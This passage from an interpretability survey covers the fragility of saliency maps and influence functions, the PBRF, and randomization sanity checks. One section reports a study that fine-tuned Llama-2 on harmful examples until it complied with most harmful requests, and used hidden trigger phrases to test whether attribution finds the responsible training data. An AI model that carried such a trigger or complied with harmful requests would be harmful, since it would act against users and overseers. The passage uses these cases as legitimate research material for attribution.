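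Ignoring the wrongly predicted validation examples can't explain the improvement, because Rank does that too and reaches only 70.6 with the head. More likely, many mislabelled examples score very low on some validation examples and very high on others, so their ranks average out to the middle but they still receive votes.

Even with voting, the choice of layer still matters in some models. On Llama-3.2 1B, voting narrowed TracIn's gap between layers 0–3 and the head from 5.1 points to 2.8, and both stayed below random removal. On Mistral, it lowered gradient cosine's accuracy for layers 8–15 from 74.5 to 72.5. Cosines can't exceed 1, so no single score can dominate their average, and voting on them may mainly discard information.

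Voting also needs many validation examples. That suits data cleaning, which aims to find training examples that hurt the model in general. But explaining one prediction, as in Yeh and colleagues' deletion tests, involves only one test example. With a single layer, its votes would rank the training examples in the same order as the original scores, so the choice of layer matters as much as before.

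## Small changes that alter the explanation or the estimate

Researchers call attribution methods "fragile" for two different reasons. One is that an invisible change to the input can completely change the explanation while the prediction stays the same, although the scores may correctly describe both inputs. The other is that an estimate of a training example's influence can match the actual effect in one network but be useless for predicting it in another that differs only in depth or regularization.

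### Nearly identical images with different explanations

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1.01, 1.00)$ the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so gradient times input assigns all the credit to $x_1$. At $(1.00, 1.01)$ the output is still 1.01, but all the credit goes to $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero switches in the same way, because the larger input stays larger along the whole path. At both points, removing either input lowers the output by at most 0.01, so the removal effects hardly change.

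Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to real photographs that alter the explanation. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, and required the predicted label to stay the same. One attack lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. A second moves the scores' centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes 300 small steps along the gradient of its goal. That gradient contains second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network, so they computed it on a smoothed copy of the network. The resulting images also altered the original network's explanations.

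Even after random changes of 8 levels, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average across 512 ImageNet photographs. This was true for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation). Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In one example, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but all three maps highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

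To explain this, Ghorbani and colleagues expand the gradient of the score $S$ around the input $x$. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\nabla_x S(x+\delta) - \nabla_x S(x) \approx H_x\,\delta,$$

where $H_x$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient never changes. For a single nonlinear unit, $S = g(w\cdot x)$, every entry of the gradient changes by the fraction

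$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\,(w\cdot\delta).$$

The number of pixels matters because many tiny changes add up in $w\cdot\delta$. With 10,000 pixels, and weights and changes all of size 0.01, $w\cdot\delta$ typically has a magnitude of about 0.01 if the signs are random. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to its weight, the sum is 1, a hundred times larger.

This one-unit model explains why dimension matters, but it can't reproduce the attacks, because all entries of the gradient change by the same fraction and the pixels keep their ranking. The perturbation also changes the prediction, which depends on the same $w\cdot x$. Changing the ranking while keeping the output constant requires several units, some of which gain slope while others lose it, as in the example with the maximum. Ghorbani and colleagues show for a two-layer network that the direction that most changes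 the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction.

### The same attack on influence scores

An influence score is the dot product of the test example's gradient with a vector that depends only on the training side:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,s_i,\qquad s_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

Changing the test image changes the test gradient but not any $s_i$. If two training examples have $s_1 = (1, 0)$ and $s_2 = (0, 1)$, changing the test gradient from $(0.5, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.5)$ moves the second example above the first in the ranking. The relevant curvature is the mixed derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input.

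Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on a classifier of roses and sunflowers. They trained only the last layer of a pre-trained network, using 1,000 photographs. Their attack takes a single step that lowers the influence of the three most influential training images. With changes of up to 8 levels, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five over 200 test photographs, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about 10 levels had much less effect, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8. In one case, the network became even more confident in its correct label for a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from similar sunflowers to pink and red roses.

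The failure is therefore inherited. In both settings, a gradient changes quickly with the input, and the same study measured the consequences in both.

But the influence estimates may still have been accurate. Training one layer on fixed features is essentially logistic regression, for which Koh and Liang found close agreement between influence functions and retraining, so the new scores are probably about as accurate for the altered photograph as the old scores were for the original. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about saliency maps, which correctly show the network's local sensitivity at both images. The network's behaviour changed between the two images.

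These changes matter when people act on the scores. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the region highlighted by a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the scan moves that region, the map is a poor guide even when the diagnosis is right. Anyone who can alter the input can also change the explanation, and checking the predicted label won't reveal the tampering.

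Component scores should have the same weakness, because in attribution patching both the gradient and the difference in activations depend on the prompt. A small change $\delta$ to the prompt's embeddings shifts the gradient by about $(\partial^2 M/\partial a\,\partial x)\,\delta$. Méloux and colleagues' circuits did change when they paraphrased the prompts, but they reworded whole datasets and did not choose the rewordings to disrupt the circuits. An attacker would search for the rewording of a single prompt that changes the scores most. Text changes a word at a time, so prompts have no exact counterpart to an invisible change in pixels.

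### Accuracy that depends on the network

The other kind of fragility concerns whether influence functions predict the result of retraining at all. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), a separate paper from the one on group influence, compares their predictions with the results of retraining across many networks.

Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough that they could invert its exact Hessian. The rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and they attribute the linear approximation's errors partly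 to this growing curvature.

They then tested larger networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each test image, they removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and continued training from the existing weights. The table gives rank correlations for digits, then photographs, with the networks in order of depth.

| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
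|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 / – | 0.82 / – | 0.35 / – |
| LeNet | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.11 / 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.14 |

Koh and Liang had reported good agreement on the small type of network, and the estimates are good here too. They mostly get worse with depth. Weight decay improves the estimates for every network on the digits, but on the photographs the estimates for three of the five are better without it. Each figure comes from a single test image. On a small network for digits, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. They also fell sharply for training images with middling influence scores, so evaluating only the top-ranked images makes the method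 look better.

On ImageNet, with two test images and 50 removals each, all correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were also unreliable. Training the network for two more passes on the full dataset changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million photographs.

### A failed replication on small networks

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

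Their experiment differs from the original, however, because they computed influence from only the last layer's gradients and retrained only that layer. In the depth experiments, the last layer has the same few weights no matter how many layers come before it, and the loss is convex in those weights, so one would expect depth to matter little. The result doesn't rule out an effect of depth when influence functions use the whole network.

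The two studies agree about larger networks. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on the digits, and the correlation dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight, gave the best influence estimates on Iris, but at larger sizes their estimates were no better than those of ordinary networks.

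Epifano and colleagues think the tests may be at fault. Their paper shows two cases with the same rank correlation of about 0.85, one in which estimated and true effects match closely and one in which they differ a lot. This objection matters more to someone who wants to know the size of an effect than to someone who only wants a ranking. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on the digits, which suggests that the digits network had left the minimum at which the influence function was computed. Epifano and colleagues conclude that flawed tests can't establish that the estimates are inaccurate, though such tests can't establish that they are accurate either.

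### The quantity that influence functions estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the mismatch with retraining to five sources. Three of them are differences between the question that retraining answers and the one that influence functions answer:

- Retraining from random weights can end in a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
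- Damping, the constant $\lambda$ added to the Hessian's diagonal, acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining also finishes the job, which changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.

The other two are genuine errors, from the linear approximation and from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

Without the first three differences, one gets the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For a model with parameters $\theta^s$ and outputs $f(\theta^s, x_i)$, it is the solution of

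$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the new output on training example $i$ is from the old one. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, so the current model is optimal before the removal. The second term, with $\epsilon = 1/n$, pushes the model to do worse on the removed example $z$. The last term keeps the parameters close to where they were.

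To see the difference, suppose the model that estimates a mean is trained on 100 numbers that average 5, training stops early at $\theta = 4$, and someone removes the number 15 from the data. Without damping, the possible answers are as follows.

| Quantity | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Retraining to convergence without the example | +0.899 |
| The same, minus the change from finishing training on all the data | −0.101 |
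| PBRF | −0.111 |
| Influence function | −0.110 |

Removing a large number should lower the mean, but plain retraining raises it, because most of the change comes from finishing the training. The influence function's estimate almost exactly matches the PBRF and is close to the adjusted retraining effect. The second row is the kind of reference Wei and colleagues use, except that they also average over the randomness in training.

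Bae and colleagues tested this on several networks by removing 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. These are the rank correlations between influence estimates and three measured effects on the test loss for handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
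| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a rank correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 is compatible with no relationship. By this standard, all of the estimates correlated with the PBRF, but none correlated with retraining from the original starting weights. Basu and colleagues found better agreement with retraining for LeNet, possibly because they removed the most influential examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

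For most networks, the two genuine errors were at least ten times smaller than the three differences in the question. In a small transformer trained on news text, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch. Depth had no strong relationship with any of the five sources. This agrees with Epifano and colleagues' result, even though Bae and colleagues used whole networks. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, which conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding that width makes the estimates worse.

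The results show that influence functions compute a well-defined quantity, but the high correlations don't show that this quantity is useful. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF from the assumptions behind practical influence functions, so we would expect the two to agree. They argue that the PBRF serves many of the usual purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. However, it doesn't estimate the effect of deleting data and retraining from scratch.

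### The dispute over language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the PBRF as its target and scaled influence functions to models with 52 billion parameters. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that they mostly do not.

They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on datasets in which they expected certain training examples to matter most. For a harmful answer, these were the 20 harmful examples; for a question from one class, the examples of the same class; and for a hidden trigger phrase, the examples with the same trigger. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example for Llama-2 belonged to the expected group. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways to approximate the inverse Hessian, and the last column gives the results of ranking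 examples by the similarity of the model's internal activations.

| Expected group | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion (5 classes) | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same grammatical task (10 classes) | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
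| Same type of calculation (10 classes) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Same trigger, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Same trigger, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since fine-tuning on the mixed data made Llama-2 comply with 90% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on benign data alone. Yet two of the influence methods almost never ranked a harmful example first, even though harmful examples made up 8% of the data. Random choice would have put one first 8% of the time, so something systematically pushed the benign examples up the ranking. The cause may be large gradients, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment with handwritten zeros, but Li and colleagues did not test a normalized influence method, which could have confirmed this.

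Most of the tests by Li and colleagues also favor methods that find similar examples. A training example of the same class is a plausible influence, but nobody measured what happens without it, and activation similarity is good at finding such examples. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect in a further test, where they fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method had selected. On the emotion and grammar data, the selections based on activation similarity gave better models, while on the calculations all methods did about equally well.

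Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures. One is that the gradients are unreliable because it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. As training continued, the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated, while activation similarity remained highly accurate.

Damping is another such change. They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, which reduces the influence function to a gradient dot product. The near-identical scores of LiSSA and the dot product in the table support this for their settings, but low rank isn't enough in general. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse multiplies a gradient's component by 10 along a direction with no curvature, and by 0.099 along one with a curvature of 10. The two matrices have nearly the same effect only if $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature in the directions where the gradients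 lie.

The third reason, which they regard as the most fundamental, is that parameter changes don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning both moved the parameters by 0.13, but harmful fine-tuning changed the rate of harmful answers by 91 percentage points and benign fine-tuning by only 0.2. However, these equal distances aren't evidence against the influence function formula, because it multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient and so depends on direction as well as distance. For example, if the test gradient is $(10, 0)$, a shift of $(0.13, 0)$ changes the loss by 1.3, while an equally long shift of $(0, 0.13)$ leaves it unchanged.

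*Under the Influence* addresses the gap in Li and colleagues' tests by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, covering grammatical phenomena and factual knowledge. On average, the examples that influence functions selected were relevant to the behaviour, but they didn't always contain the target property directly. The share and kind of relevant examples also varied between settings. This result is more favourable than Li and colleagues' verdict, but it concerns pretraining, smaller models and other approximations of the Hessian. It also suggests that class membership is an incomplete standard, since an example can matter without containing the target property.

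Current practice largely follows Bae and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the original influence functions perform poorly and presents the PBRF as one way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize grammar, estimates the PBRF and normalizes the scores by the size of the training gradient.

### Comparing the remedies

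Smoother models could help with both kinds of fragility. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training networks to limit their nonlinearity, or restricting inputs to a few discrete values, but they didn't test either defence. Weight decay helps influence estimates on some networks, but on the small digit network, correlations declined once the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.01. This remedy also requires training a different model, so it can't improve the explanation of an existing one.

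Damping, by contrast, can be applied to an existing model. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces both the linearization error and the solver error but moves the estimate further from the effect of retraining. Judging by the formula, damping might also make influence scores harder to attack. Without damping, a change of 0.01 in the test gradient along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 grows to 10, while with $\lambda = 0.1$ it grows only to about 0.1. However, damping would also suppress some real differences along flat directions.

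Better curvature estimates can remove only the errors that come from curvature. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the usual estimate, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. It is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters, so it has no negative eigenvalues. On Iris, Basu and colleagues found that the exact inverse was only slightly better than a stochastic approximation, although the gap widened with depth. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, solver error was a small part of the mismatch with retraining, so even a perfect inverse would leave most of that mismatch.

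Changing the target had by far the largest effect on measured accuracy, raising the rank correlation in one network from 0.01 to 0.99 while the estimates stayed the same. The right target depends on what someone can do with the model. A developer who can run training again may want to know how much an example contributed, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues would describe as a change in the distribution of possible models. Someone who has downloaded only the final weights can't repeat the training. For this user, Wei and colleagues propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to each example.

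## Explanations that survive randomizing the model

Some saliency maps hardly change even when the network loses everything it has learned. This fault is the opposite of fragility, where the explanation changes although the prediction stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that expose this fault.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the attribution maps before and after. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomizes the layers in sequence, from the output layer down, until no learned weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

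The other test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorized more than 95% of those labels. This network has not learned how images relate to their true classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

An explanation method fails either test if its map stays the same. If the explanation of a diagnosis from a CT scan looks the same after the model is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it contains no information about how scans relate to diagnoses.

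### Maps that changed and maps that didn't

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided map by Grad-CAM's, failed for the same reason. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

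*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that guided backpropagation also fails the randomization test on a ResNet-50, as does RectGrad, a stricter variant. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified in the backward pass gave different explanations when the weights were randomized. Methods that directly measure the effect of removing features also pass. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports near-zero correlations between their attributions before and after the whole network is randomized.

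Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after randomizing several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation between the absolute scores before and after randomization also stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern on its own. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels have a brightness of 1 and the rest are black, and the gradients of two networks are independent normal random numbers. The two maps of gradient times input are then uncorrelated, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.58 because both maps are zero on the same black pixels. Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment with one image and two random vectors, and found that the image's structure dominates, especially if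 much of the image is empty.

### Outlines from an untrained filter

To explain why the gradients of a random network can show outlines, Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies a single 3×3 convolution filter and adds up the ReLU outputs. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, only some units are active, so the gradient changes.

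A single row of pixels can show this. The brightness is 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8. Only the two units centred on the pixels next to the edge are inactive. From left to right, the two pixels before the edge have gradients of −0.3 and −0.8, and the two after it have 1.0 and 1.5. Every other pixel has a gradient of 0.7, so the edge stands out even though the filter is untrained.

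In this network, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map, because no negative gradient reaches the ReLU units. The derivation therefore explains where the outlines come from, but not why only guided backpropagation keeps them in deep networks. This is probably because the plain gradient adds up many positive and negative paths, which leaves mostly noise in a deep random network. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every layer, so there is less cancellation and the result depends more on which units the image activates. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions, including random weights.

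An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may accept it as the reason for the label "bird", so looking at the maps can't replace the randomization test.

### Disputes about the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights but object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. They compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers. For each of 1,000 images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, although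 they do worse in the randomization test.

One reason for the discrepancy is that noise improves a method's result in the randomization test. Many studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on the covariance between corresponding patches. Binder and colleagues prove that maps with zero covariance, such as pure noise, score close to the best possible result. Suppose a method always returns the same edge map and adds fresh noise with nine times the map's variance. Two of its maps have a correlation of only 0.1, so the method seems to depend on the weights even though it doesn't. Gradients in deep networks are already noisy, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* suggests that randomizing the weights may make them noisier.

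The other reason is that a correct explanation should stay partly the same during cascading randomization, which leaves the lower layers trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in an image, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights in the layers above. When Binder and colleagues randomized a VGG-16 above layer 12, the LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the lake.

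Large activations also tend to remain important after the weights are randomized. Suppose ten activations of 10 and ten of 1 feed a unit with random weights. If the large ones make a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute at least as much is about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signal, because they let much of it bypass a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones. The explanation barely changed, which is appropriate if the output barely changes.

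These arguments are strong reasons not to treat a moderate similarity as a failure, but they don't justify guided backpropagation, whose maps survive even when every layer is random. Its good result in the occlusion test doesn't justify it either, because a map that outlines the main object will do well at occlusion whenever the classifier relies on that object, even if the map would look the same for a classifier that doesn't.

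Whether a method passes can also depend on how the test is set up. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations also suggest this. Binder and colleagues also report that Yona and Greenfeld traced some failures to the choice of task. In the example with black pixels, the correlation between the absolute scores falls from 0.58 to 0.26 if four fifths of the image are bright instead of one fifth, even though the gradients are equally random. A method can therefore look worse on handwritten digits than on photographs that fill the frame.

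The result of a randomization test can also depend on which layer is randomized. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains why a model rates two images as similar. Shuffling the weights of one layer produced an explanation map that still had a correlation of 0.92 with the original, while shuffling any of the other three layers alone lowered the correlation to about 0.1. Someone who had tested only the layer with the 0.92 correlation would have rejected the method.

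Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the explanation. Passing means that the scores depend on something that changed with the weights, but not that they are accurate, since noise also passes. A map that never changes is useless for debugging a model, but one that changes somewhat less than another isn't necessarily worse.

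*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It also compares maps when every convolutional and linear layer is random, so no trained layers remain to keep the maps similar. But it still reports the rank correlation of absolute scores, which can stay high just because both maps are multiplied by the same input.

### Ranking training examples with a random model

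Hanawa and colleagues, who found that gradient cosine did best in their class tests, also applied the randomization test to training examples. For each test example, they ranked the training examples with a trained model and again with a randomly initialized one, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A score that depends on what the model learned should give a correlation near zero.

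The table shows the average correlations for four of their neural networks. Vehicle and Segment are small datasets of numerical features.

| Training examples ranked by | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Vehicle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, any similarity measure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last-layer activations, distance | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Last-layer activations, cosine | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
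| Last-layer activations, dot product | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| All activations, distance | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| All activations, cosine | 0.78 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.77 |
| All activations, dot product | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Influence function | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

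Raw-input similarity fails trivially because it never uses the model. The gradient scores stayed within the range expected by chance on every dataset. Of the scores that use the model, only activation similarities had correlations above 0.7. On MNIST and Segment, these were the three that use all layers, and on Vehicle, the two dot products.

The Vehicle result probably comes from the length of the activation vectors. The dot product of the activations has a correlation of 0.97, while their cosine, which ignores length, has a correlation near zero. If a few training examples have very long activation vectors in both networks, they will rank near the top of both lists.

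Hanawa and colleagues count the last-layer distance and cosine as passing, although both correlate at about 0.6 on Segment. They require a correlation close to zero, so these two are doubtful as well.

### The loss factor and the feature factor

The near-zero correlations of the gradient scores are harder to interpret than they seem. In logistic regression, the gradient dot product is the product of two examples' residuals, multiplied by the similarity of their raw inputs. Randomizing the weights changes the residuals but not the inputs.

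Suppose three training examples have the same label as the test example, and their input similarities to it are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The trained model's residuals on them are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, so their scores are 0.018, 0.030 and 0.120 (leaving out the test example's residual, which is the same for all three). An untrained model that gives every label a probability of 0.5 has a residual of 0.5 on each, so the scores are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The ranking is reversed, with a rank correlation of −1, even though the feature factor is the same in both models.

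With two classes, gradient cosine can pass without any change in the sizes of the scores, because a different predicted label for the test example only reverses their signs. Whenever the random model agrees with the trained one, the two rankings are the same, and whenever it disagrees, one is the exact reverse of the other. If the models agree half the time, correlations of 1 and −1 average to zero. (Hanawa and colleagues' datasets had at least four classes, so their results won't be this extreme.)

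One could separate the two factors by computing the scores on both models with the trained model's residuals. In logistic regression, the correlation would then be exactly 1. In a deep network, where the features depend on the weights, it would show how much the learned features affect the ranking. Using gradients of the model's raw outputs instead of its loss would also remove the residual. Hanawa and colleagues' randomization results don't include such a control, and the correlations of about 0.8 for MNIST activations suggest that it could matter. A layer's weight gradient is the product of its input activations and an error signal from the layers above, and after randomization the activations may keep much of their similarity structure while the error signals change completely.

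A high correlation under this control would mean that the ranking isn't evidence of what the model has learned to treat as similar. The influence score could still be correct. In logistic regression, for example, the effect of deleting an example depends on raw-input similarity because the model has no other features.

### Useful scores from untrained models

A random model's scores can be informative even if randomizing the weights destroys the ranking. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed influence functions, TracIn and TRAK on untrained networks for handwritten digits and for photographs of cats and dogs. All three methods predicted the outcomes of retraining and detected flipped labels better than chance. TRAK did best, and improved as they averaged over more random networks. Representer points did about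 as well as guessing.

This doesn't contradict Hanawa and colleagues, because two rankings can share some real information and still pass the test. As a rough illustration, suppose a trained model's scores correlate at 0.3 with the true effects and a random model's scores at 0.1. If the two sets of scores have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.03, too small for Hanawa and colleagues to distinguish from zero.

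The shared information comes from the data and the architecture. Two similar images with the same label push the weights in similar directions even before training begins. Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores are used for. A developer can use them to choose data for a future model. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected fine-tuning texts for GPT-2 with gradients from before the fine-tuning, and this worked about as well as using gradients from afterwards. But a method's success with other weights is not a reason to use it to explain why one particular trained model gave an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual benchmark can't test such explanations, because it measures how training runs turn out in general, not what happened in a specific model.

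### Random transformers and component scores

For model components, researchers have mostly tested the objects that receive scores, not the scores themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews this work. Its title refers to a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a BERT with random weights predicts the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in randomly initialized transformers, and an exhaustive study of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks.

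These results concern features and circuits, not the accuracy of attribution scores. If features similar to a sparse autoencoder feature appear in a random transformer, that casts doubt on the claim that the trained model learned the concept, but attribution patching could still estimate the feature's effect perfectly. A good feature can also have an inaccurate score because of saturation or cancellation.

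Another common control keeps the trained weights and randomizes the choice of components. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removes randomly chosen attention heads, matching the number in each layer to the heads under study, and measures performance on an induction task, where the model must continue a repeated pattern. Pythia 1B scored 4% with no heads removed. Removing one random set of heads raised the score to 36%, while eight other random sets gave scores from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%. A single random draw can therefore be badly misleading. This control tests whether the selected heads are special within the trained model, but not whether the scoring method would have singled out some heads in an untrained one.

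No published study seems to have tested how attribution-patching scores, or gradient scores for neurons, change when a transformer's weights are randomized. Whether component attribution has the same failure is therefore an open question.

The randomization test used for saliency maps wouldn't work for attention heads. A pixel stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, but a head is part of the network. Before training, the heads in a layer are interchangeable, so the third head of a random layer has no more in common with the third head of the trained layer than with any other. Within a layer, the expected correlation between trained and fully random scores is therefore zero for any attribution method, so passing the test is no evidence that a method's scores depend on what the model learned.

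Across positions in the text, however, the scores could be highly correlated even if the models are unrelated. In Nanda's example, the two prompts are identical for the first nine of 14 tokens, so attribution patching gives zeros there whatever the weights. If the remaining differences are all the same size and the gradients are random, the absolute scores of two unrelated models have a correlation of about 0.5. These zeros have the same effect as black pixels in gradient times input, so the comparison should leave them out.

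A better test is whether a random network gives equally convincing results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on many randomized networks and counting how many match the trained network's result. If the trained network beats all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper also suggests randomizing only one block, or using partly trained checkpoints, to find where an effect comes from.

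For attribution patching, one could compare the share of the total absolute score that comes from the ten highest-scoring heads. Circuit faithfulness is less suitable because it divides by the whole model's performance on the task, which is close to zero in a random network. Scoring every head of GPT-2 Small in 20 random networks takes 40 forward and 20 backward passes per pair of prompts, which is less computation than patching each of the model's 144 heads once.
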